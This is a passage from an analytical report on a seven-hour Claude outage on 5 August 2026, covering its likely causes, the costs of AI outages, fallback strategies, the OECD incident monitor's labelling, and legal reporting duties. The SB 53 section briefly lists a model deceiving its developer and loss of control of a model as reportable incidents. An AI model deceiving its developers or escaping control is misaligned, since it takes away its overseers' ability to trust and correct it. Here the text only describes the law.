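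The routing bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. At first it affected under 1% of requests to Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Kellogg notes that routing was also "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong servers tended to stay on them. The corruption bug came from a wrong setting that occasionally made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, and could make the model skip the most likely next token.

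These bugs lasted for days or weeks. Anthropic's tests missed the problem because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that users complained about, and the three bugs overlapped in confusing ways. In response, Anthropic corrected the routing, undid the faulty changes and ran stricter quality tests on the live service.

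The three faults caused bad answers rather than failed requests, so none of them directly explains the outage of 5 August. But they do show how a fault can affect only some models. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and a bug on one type affects only the models that use it. If the four failing models relied on a type of chip that Haiku 4.5 didn't use, a fault there would make those four fail and leave Haiku 4.5 working. Anthropic hasn't published which models ran on which chips that day.

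The compute shortage may also have played a less direct role. IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025) reproduces a notice about one earlier episode, in which Anthropic attributed the problem to an update to its inference software and said it often changes that software to improve efficiency. A company short of chips has good reason to keep making such changes, and each one risks breaking something.

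Anthropic's post-mortem of April 2026 is the least relevant. In it, the company traced six weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product itself, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The symptoms varied because each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule. The 5 August fault hit named models across several products at once, including the API, so its cause was almost certainly in a layer beneath the individual products.

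### How the candidates rank

The table sets the candidates against the features of the main fault.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost capacity (failed servers, slow network or bad deployment) | Several models, partial failure and a long repair, as in January and March | No direct evidence |
| Surge in demand | Compute shortage and a recent launch | Began at a quiet hour for America and ended at a busy one |
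| Failure of a control system | Can lock engineers out for hours | Usually stops everything |
| Bug in inference software | Can affect only some models | Published cases gave bad answers, not errors |

Lost capacity is the most likely explanation for the main fault. It doesn't require demand to have risen at the same time, and the two faults of similar length that Anthropic has explained both involved lost capacity. It is much harder to tell what caused the loss. The March network fault followed the most similar course, but staff took over six hours to reach "identified" in March, whereas they used that status from the start on 5 August. A deployment fault like January's fits the early diagnosis better, but fits the long repair slightly less well. Failed machines fit the evidence about as well as either.

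A pure surge in demand is the second most likely cause. Anthropic was clearly running with little spare capacity, which matters even if a surge didn't start the fault. With more idle servers, the same loss of servers might have gone unlogged, so the surge and lost-capacity explanations overlap. A control system collapse and a software bug both look less likely, though a bug that crashes servers would count as lost capacity.

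The explanations rank differently for the late Opus 5 fault, where overload looks at least as good as any other. The errors came during the American morning, less than an hour after a repair, on a model that had been failing regularly since its launch. Stalled agents and people who had put off their work would have been returning at about that time. A rush of retries should have struck within minutes of the 13:08 fix, and the fault was posted 43 minutes after it, but Anthropic's posts usually lag behind the errors they describe, so the errors may have started sooner.

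Alternatively, the first repair may have been incomplete. Anthropic had also opened a second entry for a relapse in March, but it had already closed the first. In January the first fix failed 42 minutes after staff announced it, almost exactly the interval on 5 August. Opus 5 was also the last model to recover on 22 September, 35 minutes after Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic. A partial repair and a busy morning could easily have combined, if Anthropic had restored Opus 5 to enough servers to handle European traffic but not New York's.

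## What is lost when an AI service stops, and what fallback saves

No named person appears to have publicly described the work they lost on 5 August. McNeal quoted no users, and the counts of user reports don't show what anyone was doing when Claude failed. Accounts may exist in company chat rooms or in languages other than English, and companies have little reason to announce that a supplier's outage stopped their product. The lack of accounts is therefore only slight evidence that the harm was small.

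People did describe other Claude outages. On 25 February one user posted that Claude had gone down "in the middle of something", according to IBTimes UK's *Claude AI Down Again; At Least 10,000 Users Are Experiencing Issues* (2026). Outlook Business reproduced a comment from the fault of 24 August in which another user predicted that people running agents overnight "will find their work undone in the morning", but did not report a loss of their own. Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI*, a summary of a press report, describes a developer who turned to other tasks because coding by hand might be slower. All three accounts come from people who chose to speak up, so they are better evidence of the kinds of harm than of how common it was.

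### Delay, lost work and failures passed on

The outage delayed the developer who did other tasks. If those tasks needed doing anyway, it may have done little more than change the developer's plans.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer gap. Ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, went without language models for four working days and wrote 200 diary entries. Some put tasks off until the study ended, and one gave up on organising information. Another stopped polishing English emails to a professor. An English teacher took much longer to prepare materials, so they rearranged their schedule or worked overtime. A count of finished work would not capture the lower standards or the unpaid extra hours.

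The participants had agreed to stop, so they could plan around it. One said she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due, which suggests the study missed the people with the most to lose. On the other hand, their four-day break was far longer than the seven-hour outage on 5 August, when many requests probably still succeeded.

Lost work differs from delay because someone has to redo it. It includes half-finished edits and messages that the service didn't save. Agents that people leave running overnight are especially at risk. San Francisco lost no office hours on 5 August, but a job that someone there started before bed would have run into the outage, and its owner might not have found out until morning.

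In the third case, the outage harms the customers of a business that uses Claude. NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on August 24, 2026* (2026) describes a scheduled program that calls Claude, gets no response, and fails without raising an alert, so the owner hears about it from a customer. NoCrash sells alerts for this problem, so it has a reason to stress it, but the mechanism is plausible. It also means some of the harm of 5 August would never have appeared in complaints about Claude.

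### Stock trading during ChatGPT outages

Outages are useful natural experiments because they cut off many people at once, usually for reasons unrelated to their work. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used them to test whether investors relied on ChatGPT. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*.

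The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during an outage, and for those with many short-term institutional shareholders. Investors using ChatGPT to digest the news would explain this pattern better than a chance run of quiet trading days would. Still, eight outages is a small sample, and 6% is a large effect for a tool that had been public for less than a year.

*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found a similar fall in trading among private investors. In five-minute intervals during ChatGPT outages, their trading volume was 5.6% lower and they made 6.3% fewer trades. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and outages shorter than 30 minutes.

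Neither figure measures money lost. An investor who holds off for an hour may trade later or may have avoided a mistake. Cheng told Lee that the fear that one tool's outage could shut down the market is "unwarranted" because large institutions now use several AI tools. The 2023 results suggest that many investors then either had no second tool or didn't switch quickly.

### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

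Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Two groups of economists studied the ban's effect on programmers and reached different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before Italy's ban with the four after it, and subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This difference-in-differences design works only if Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as the rest without the ban.

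On a typical day 23% of the users produced some output, and the ban had no detectable effect on that share. The standard error gives a 95% range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%, so the study can't rule out a small loss. But Italian users resolved roughly a third fewer of the bug reports and requests on their projects. Users with newer accounts, whom the researchers treated as less experienced, became about 8% more likely to produce some output on a given day. One possible reason is that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers, which beginners found hard to spot and slow to fix.

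The ban was easy to get around. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's country, jumped in Italy. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, kept working. The study therefore measured the loss of one convenient tool among several.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over four months, with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that productivity, which they measured by new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. They also found that ChatGPT raised beginners' output, the opposite of Kreitmeir and Raschky's result.

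Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days is too short, because software passes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. That is a fair objection to using the short window to measure ChatGPT's value, but the short window is the closer match for a seven-hour outage. The short-window result suggests that programmers in 2023 could lose their chatbot for a few days without much visible effect on their output.

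Both studies are now dated, because programmers in 2023 typically asked a chatbot a question and copied the answer, while many in 2026 left whole tasks to an agent.

### Evidence from 2026

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, has the most relevant results for 5 August. Wu built a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 technology companies and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records new trading programs and the trades they make. The next table compares the number of operators who released a new trading program after an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI with the normal number.

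| Day | Operators releasing a program | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the disruption | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |

Over the first three days, the total shortfall was 85% of one normal day's releases. Extra releases on the fourth day made up for about a quarter of that, although the range for that day includes no rebound. The later dip is consistent with code taking a day or two to go from writing to release.

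Programs already in use kept trading at their normal rate. They don't call a language model while trading, because they have to act within milliseconds and a call takes seconds. A company that uses Claude to write its software can therefore fall behind during an outage, but a company whose product calls Claude for every customer stops serving some of them.

The outage of 5 August meets Wu's criteria for length and type, so it is probably one of the 404 disruptions in the analysis. But the numbers behind the table are small. Wu identified 2,892 new trading programs in 768 days, or about four a day, so a one-third fall means roughly one fewer program a day. The blockchain also doesn't record which AI tools an operator uses. The effect was weaker on a second blockchain, Base, where 12% fewer operators released programs two days after a disruption.

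Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied people who lost one model but could still use others. When US export controls made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days in June, 297 developers who had been using it switched almost at once, mostly to the older Opus 4.8. The share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) merged into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with a 95% range from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher. The developers opened about five pull requests a day throughout.

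This is the best evidence on what is lost by switching models, but pull requests are accepted too easily for it to show every loss. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of the merges were approved by the person who had opened the pull request, and over 90% of pull requests were already being accepted before Fable 5 came out. A weaker model could have taken people extra hours or produced worse code without changing the acceptance rate.

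### Why these effects don't give a cost for 5 August

It is tempting to take one of these percentages, multiply it by the number of Claude users and put a price on the outage. A proper estimate would look more like this:

cost = value of the work due × share that failed × share nobody rerouted × share nobody made up later

Anthropic published no error rate for 5 August, and estimates based on the rates it gave for two other faults, around 10% and 0.4%, would differ 25-fold. The share of failed requests can also differ from the share of failed work, because one failure can stop a long agent job. Wu's rebound is a rough guide to how much work people make up later, but only for one unusual trade. There is no public figure for how many people moved to another model or company that day.

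The value at stake had also changed since the studies of 2023. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which used data on more than 100,000 developers, found that three generations of coding tools raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. If a tool raises output by a share *g*, losing it completely cuts output by *g* ÷ (1 + *g*), so the matching losses are 29%, 58% and 64%. These figures are closer to upper limits than to estimates, because they assume that nobody switches tools or catches up later, and because the study found much smaller gains in finished software.

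*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a similar effect from heavy use. Microsoft engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks when they didn't use it, at the same measured effort. Engineers may save Copilot for work it does well, so losing it might reduce their output by less than the comparison implies.

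People were also spending much more time with these tools. According to Anthropic, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week using it. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), a theoretical paper, models the extra loss in an outage as κ*zb*, where *z* is the severity of the shock, *b* is the gap between what the job demands and what the worker can do unaided, and κ sets how much that gap matters. Under this formula, the same outage causes a greater loss each year if workers keep handing over skills to AI. A junior developer in the Korean diary study said he could not "even catch a bug".

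However, Wu cites a study in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. It isn't clear that the finding applies to programming. Support staff answer similar questions every day, but a programmer who has left a whole feature to an agent may have learned much less.

### Fallback, step by step

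The simplest fallback is to wait and try again, with a longer wait after each failure. If a program waits 1 second, then 2, then 4, its *n*th retry comes 2ⁿ − 1 seconds after the first attempt. Two retries cover 3 seconds and ten cover 17 minutes. On 5 August the fix came 6 hours 3 minutes after Anthropic's first post. If a program had made its first attempt at the time of that post, its first retry after the fix would have been the fifteenth, about nine hours after the first attempt and three hours after the fix.

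Programmers therefore usually cap the wait at about a minute and vary it randomly, so that thousands of programs don't all return at once and add to the load. For a long fault, it is better to queue the job and run it after recovery. This works well for an overnight report but not for a customer waiting for an answer.

The next fallback is another Claude model. On 5 August, three of the obvious choices were failing too. Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 weren't on Anthropic's list of affected models, and if Opus 4.8 was working, Hua's results suggest that many programmers could have switched to it without losing much. Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 were probably also usable during the second fault, which IsDown lists for Opus 5 alone. Switching could also have helped during the fault of 22 September, when, according to Anthropic, Fable recovered about 35 minutes before Opus 5.

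The third option is to reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. A company has to set this up in advance, with an account, separate login details and enough quota. This would have helped on 5 August if the fault was confined to servers that handle only Anthropic's direct traffic, but not if it was in something all the routes share, such as the model software. We don't know whether these routes worked that day, because Anthropic's log doesn't cover them and there seems to be no public report from a customer on either cloud.

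Finally, a company can send its requests to another AI provider. Its software has to detect the failure, convert the request to that provider's format, and convert the answer back. A person can switch by opening another provider's chatbot. One participant in the study by Oh and colleagues already moved between ChatGPT and Grok when she wanted a second opinion.

Switching to another model is harder for programs than for people. The new model may follow the same instructions or use tools differently, or return text in a format that the next program can't read. These errors are worse than an outage in one respect, because the request appears to succeed. Hua's developers had few of these problems because they stayed with Claude and kept the same coding tool.

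The remedy is to test the backup beforehand, which takes a fair amount of work. Suppose the usual model gets a task right 95% of the time and the backup only 90%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a team needs about 430 test cases on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It has to repeat the tests whenever either company replaces its model. In the two months before the outage, Anthropic released three of the four models that failed on 5 August. For a small business that calls Claude a few times a day, accepting the outages may be cheaper than testing a backup.

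### Two services at 99.46%

A second supplier looks extremely effective on paper. The Claude API's published uptime of 99.46% leaves it down for 0.54% of the time, or about 700 minutes in 90 days. Suppose a rival has the same uptime and the two fail independently, meaning that a fault at one doesn't change the chance of a fault at the other. The chance that both are down at a given moment is then

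0.0054 × 0.0054 = 0.000029

Ninety days contain 129,600 minutes, so the two would be down together for just under 4 minutes. The published figure probably leaves out the 5 August incident, but counting all 429 minutes of it would raise the overlap only to about 6 minutes.

The calculation assumes that switching takes no time. Anthropic logged 12 faults on its models, logins and main products between 12 and 26 August, a rate that would give 72 in 90 days. If a customer needed 5 minutes to notice each fault and switch, it would lose up to six hours of service over that period, far more than the 4 minutes when both services would be down. Detecting faults quickly and automatically therefore matters more than the rival's uptime.

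The assumption that Claude and the backup fail independently is also weak. The table shows how the joint failure changes when the backup is down for a larger share of Claude's 700 minutes of downtime.

| Share of Claude's downtime when the backup is also down | Joint failure in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 0.54% (independent) | 4 min |
| 5% | 35 min |
| 10% | 70 min |
| 27% | 3 h 9 min |

The 27% comes from Wu's registry, where that share of the AI faults with a stated cause began at a cloud supplier. It would apply only if all those faults also hit the backup, and that assumption is too pessimistic for a customer who chooses a rival on a different cloud. The true share is also uncertain, because 95% of the companies' reports give no cause.

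### Why AI companies fail together

Two AI services can most clearly fail at once when they share a supplier. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare disrupted services around the world, including ChatGPT, according to Oh and colleagues. Cloudflare also relays traffic to the Claude API, so a customer who used OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic could have lost both through one fault at a company it had no contract with. A supplier fault of this kind doesn't fit the 5 August outage, when the problems were tied to particular models.

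An outage at one company can also strain others. When Claude fails, some users switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, which then have to handle the extra load. Free Press Journal's *Claude AI Is Down In India* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a series of Claude errors in early 2026 on "unprecedented demand" after a rapid rise in popularity. Those users weren't necessarily leaving a service that had failed, but users who were would strain the servers in the same way.

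Coding agents may be the most vulnerable to such a rush, because so many people rely on the same one. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of the visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code. If a tenth of Claude Code's share moved to the other agents, their workload would rise by almost half. The real increase would probably be smaller, because Amplifying counts some agents' work in larger units than others and its data leave out private projects. Some rival tools also run on Claude, so they couldn't take on extra work while it was down.

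It is hard to tell how often this happens. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had faults on 3 September, which could reflect users moving between them, a shared supplier or coincidence. No rival is known to have had comparable trouble on 5 August, and most of America was asleep for much of that outage, so any rush to rivals was probably modest.

Some shared dependencies lie outside the AI companies. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that several GitHub services were unavailable for over seven hours after traffic outgrew a component in one data centre. Monthly code changes on the site had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April. A programmer could have kept working on a local copy with any agent, but switching to a second AI company wouldn't have helped get the finished code back onto GitHub.

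## How incident registers and laws class an outage

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on economic policy, lists the 5 August outage in its register of "AI incidents". It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, but there is no public account of what anyone lost in the outage. Several laws use similar terms to define when a company must report a failure, so the wording can matter a good deal to Anthropic.

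### How the OECD's monitor works

The register, which the OECD calls the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it starts from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini filters out events that seem unrelated to AI harm. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. Finally, another OpenAI model, o3-mini, uses three articles from highly ranked outlets to write a summary and fill in details such as the harm type.

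The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* examines about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many of these it includes, around 10 and around 30. In mid-September 2026 the monitor's front page listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards and still had a "beta" label.

The OECD warns that it doesn't verify the news reports and that the entries don't represent its official views. Most press coverage of 5 August took its facts from Anthropic's log, so the register isn't an independent source on the outage. It is more useful as an example of how a public body's software classes such an event.

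### The entry for 5 August

The OECD entry describes a global outage of Claude's chat, API and code services. According to the model's explanation beneath it, the news coverage mentioned no injury, rights violation or property damage, but the event was still an AI incident because a malfunction had disrupted the system's intended function and affected users. The entry lists the harm type as "Economic/Property".

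The harm type therefore has no visible basis in the explanation. One model may have assigned the label while another filled in the harm type, which would account for the mismatch. The field can also stay empty, as it did for a ChatGPT fault in May.

The summary dates the outage to 5 June. This mistake is easy to miss because Claude did have a fault that day. VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026) reports that the fault ran from 15:08 to 18:27 UTC and affected Sonnet 4.6 and four versions of Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8. None of those models was on Anthropic's list for 5 August. That list included Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Opus 5, which hadn't been released by 5 June.

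The entry names no models, so readers can't tell the two events apart by model. But it describes a fix in place and recovery still being monitored, which matches Anthropic's log for 5 August between 13:08 and 14:14 UTC.

The monitor's entries for other outages contain similar errors. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) dates an 11 May fault to 11 June, and OECD's *Simultaneous Outage Hits Major AI Services Worldwide* (2026) dates a fault of 3 September 2026 to 3 June 2024. In all three entries the day of the month is right but the month is wrongly given as June. News stories often say only "on Thursday" or "on the 5th", so the model may be filling in the missing month. Anyone who counted Claude's outages by these dates would put the August outage in June and could easily merge it with the real June outage.

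### Does lost service meet the definition?

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, "directly or indirectly", to at least one of four kinds of harm (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*).

| Clause | Harm | What is known about 5 August |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Injury or harm to people's health, including mental health | No known case |
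| (b) | Disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure | No known case |
| (c) | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | No known case |
| (d) | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Financial loss likely but undocumented |

Clause (d) matters most here. Perset and Aranda interpret "property" to include financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation, as well as physical damage, and they set no minimum amount. If a small company paid overtime or refunded a customer because Claude was failing, that loss would seem to count. Four models were failing for about seven hours, so someone almost certainly lost money, and the outage probably met the definition. But the monitor's entry doesn't identify any such loss.

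Lost service alone shouldn't be enough to make an outage an AI incident. The definition separates a malfunction from the harm it leads to, and if the malfunction counted as its own harm, every fault in every AI product would be an AI incident. The 5 August entry follows roughly this reasoning.

Clause (b) could apply to a different outage. Perset and Aranda note that some countries count the financial and electoral systems as critical, so a Claude fault that stopped a bank's payments might qualify. An outage that affected only Claude's ordinary users would not qualify, unless a country decided that the service was critical.

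I think Claude malfunctioned in the relevant sense, even if the failed requests were the fault of servers or networks and not of the model. The OECD defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works out how to produce outputs from its inputs, and a system that returns an error has failed to do that.

If the monitor found no actual harm, "hazard" would have been a more natural label, because it includes near misses. The model ruled out that label for 5 August, apparently because the malfunction had occurred, although the definition depends on whether harm occurred.

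Perset and Aranda also allow smaller incidents to add up to a "serious" one. Claude's repeated faults in the summer of 2026 might therefore deserve more attention as a group than the outage of 5 August by itself. The monitor creates a separate entry for each event in the news, so it is poorly suited to showing how incidents add up.

### The same label for different reasons

The monitor gave other outages the same label for varying reasons. On 23 June Claude failed for about an hour and a half, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic’s Claude Recovers After 90-Minute Multi-Model Outage*. In OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), the model classed the disruption as harm that had already occurred. The OECD entry for the Claude outage of 27 July says that Claude isn't critical infrastructure and that no other significant harm was known. It calls the event a "limited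 incident", a category that the OECD's definitions don't contain.

The OECD's entries on two ChatGPT outages contradict each other more sharply. OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) describes the fault of 19 July as disruption to critical infrastructure, although its summary mentions only a little over 250 complaints. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), which covers another outage six days later, includes a model-written assessment that ChatGPT is not critical infrastructure. In the text published on the OECD's site, the model first classed the outage as neither an incident nor a hazard, then reversed that conclusion, and then repeated one sentence dozens of times until the text broke off.

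| Date | Service | Reason for calling it an AI incident | Harm type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | ChatGPT, Codex | A malfunction, with no harm beyond inconvenience | Blank |
| 23 June | Claude | Disruption is itself a harm | Economic/Property |
| 19 July | ChatGPT | Harm to critical infrastructure and communities | Economic/Property, Reputational |
| 25 July | ChatGPT, Codex | None that holds together | Economic/Property |
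| 27 July | Claude | Disruption is itself a harm, though "limited" | Economic/Property |
| 5 August | Claude | A malfunction affecting users | Economic/Property |

A likely cause is that the models classify each event separately from its news coverage, without a rule about outages. The table can't show how often they reject an outage, because the register omits rejected events. But the six entries suggest that the label "AI incident" indicates almost nothing about how bad an outage was. Anthropic graded the 5 August outage "minor", and the people who chose that grade could at least see the error rate.

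Incident counts are unreliable too. The faults of 3 September seem to have two entries, both of which describe ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failing together. One links the faults to a possible problem at Microsoft's cloud, while the other, OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), also lists Gemini. To prevent duplicates, the monitor compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones on file, but a summary with the wrong year might well be harder to match.

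Human editors would face a similar problem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask when an AI incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure should count once or many times. Anthropic opened two entries on 5 August and had logged five other faults in the previous two days. Without a published cause, nobody outside the company can tell how many separate problems there were.

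### Should registers count outages?

The best argument for counting outages is that they show how many people depend on a few suppliers. The monitor already includes a case of this dependence. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards wrongly suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a financial technology company based in Argentina, and cut its staff off from data and routine work, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). The effect on staff was much like an outage, so it would be odd for the monitor to record that mistake but leave out a fault that affected customers around the world.

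The two cases differ because an automated decision about particular users caused the trouble at Belo. Someone interested in how AI systems behave could reasonably include Belo and leave out the 5 August outage, but anyone interested in what happens when companies lose access to AI would want both.

Other registers use different criteria. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition used by AIAAIC, a public repository of AI controversies, which covers sudden public events that take the form of a "disruption" and cause or could cause harm. The outage of 5 August clearly fits that definition. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a scheme that includes cloud outages among its incident types and grades them by reach, rating regional outages and partial loss of service "moderate". The AI Incident Database, which has human editors,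 requires an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Its *Incident 642* concerns a bug that made ChatGPT answer with nonsense. ChatGPT was still running, so the fault might not have shown up in an uptime figure.

The opposing worry is that reports of routine faults will crowd out reports of harmful behaviour by AI systems. In mid-September the monitor's newest entries included websites with AI-generated sexual images of about 1,200 people, and AI-guided drones attacking Ukraine. The monitor's severity field could separate such cases from a chatbot failure, but of the outage entries described above, only the one for 19 July has it filled in.

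Outages are also easier to notice than many other harms. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), a harm appears in a database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, records it and reports it, and the database picks up the report. A Claude outage goes through all these steps within hours, whereas nobody may ever detect that a credit-scoring model penalises people in certain postcodes. A register built from news will therefore tend to hold too many outages relative to slow or hidden harms, even if its editors apply the definition perfectly.

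Outages may take up only a modest share of the register as a whole. Ookla counted 51 high-disruption days for AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, a figure IEEE ComSoc also reported. If each had produced one entry, outages would have made up roughly 2% to 6% of that quarter's total, depending on which of the OECD's daily figures is right. The effect on trends could be larger, since the number of such days had risen more than eightfold in a year. The OECD does draw conclusions from its entries. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share changes.

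Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts combine how often AI does harm, how widely people use it and how readily anyone reports it. They recommend starting with a precise question of the form "among these cases, how many had this outcome in this period?" For 5 August, the obvious question is how many requests to the four models failed that day. Anthropic could answer that from its own records, but the compilers of a news-based register couldn't.

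*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) screened the monitor's reports for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed to it, rather than relying on the monitor's labels. This left 6,129 incidents, about a third of the number of entries on the monitor's front page a few days later. Much of that gap comes from removing hazards and duplicates, so it doesn't measure how many labels were wrong.

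Their results also weaken the case for giving outages much space. They compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies had described to investors. The filings covered the right type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Status pages, user reports and commercial trackers already record outages. The record of 5 August has serious gaps, but most harms that AI causes are much less well documented.

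On balance, it seems right for incident registers to record outages under a separate label, with the duration and, where the company discloses it, the share of failed requests. That would keep the evidence about dependence on AI without classing seven hours of errors with AI-assisted crimes.

### What the law required

A legal definition can oblige a company to report, which the OECD's label can't. The table covers the main candidates for 5 August.

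| Law | Who must report | Threshold | Did it cover Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | "Serious incident" | Not merely for offering Claude |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incident" | Almost certainly |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | Yes |
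| EU's DORA | Banks and other financial firms | "Major" technology incident | Apparently not as a "critical" supplier |
| UK critical third parties regime | Suppliers chosen by the Treasury | Major incidents affecting critical services | No |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident resembles the OECD's but is stricter. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an AI system's malfunction must lead to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

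Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* notes that the Commission's draft guidance gives "AI system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction. To be a serious incident, the downtime must also cause one of the listed harms. The outage of 5 August ended the same day, so any disruption it caused to infrastructure would be hard to call irreversible. A very large financial loss to a customer might count as serious harm to property, but no such case is known.

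Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for hiring and lending. A company that built such a tool on Claude would have to consider its own duty to report. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other cases.

Probably no one had to meet those deadlines on 5 August. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives August 2026 as the month Article 73 would start to apply. But an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

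Anthropic's more direct duty comes from Article 55. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This category covers the most capable models, so it probably includes Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Again, the duty is hard to apply to the outage because no serious harm is known. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the authorities don't have to publish the reports they receive, so one might exist without the public knowing.

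### California's SB 53

SB 53 is California's law on the most powerful AI models. McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* names Anthropic among the companies the law covers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

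The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, which Sidhu and colleagues set out in full. They are:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Nothing known about 5 August comes close to any of the four items on the list. Even an outage that caused $1 billion in damage would fit poorly, since the list is about dangerous models rather than unavailable ones.

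Sidhu and colleagues note that deception can be reportable before it has hurt anyone. SB 53 is therefore broader than the OECD's definition in one way, because a model that misled Anthropic's staff could trigger a report even if no customer was harmed. It is far narrower on outages, and even a week-long one that cost customers millions probably wouldn't trigger a report.

Outsiders couldn't easily check whether Anthropic had filed a report. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't obtain the filings through records requests, and that the state's summaries don't begin until 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, but they would have to explain why the event qualified.

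### Rules for suppliers to banks

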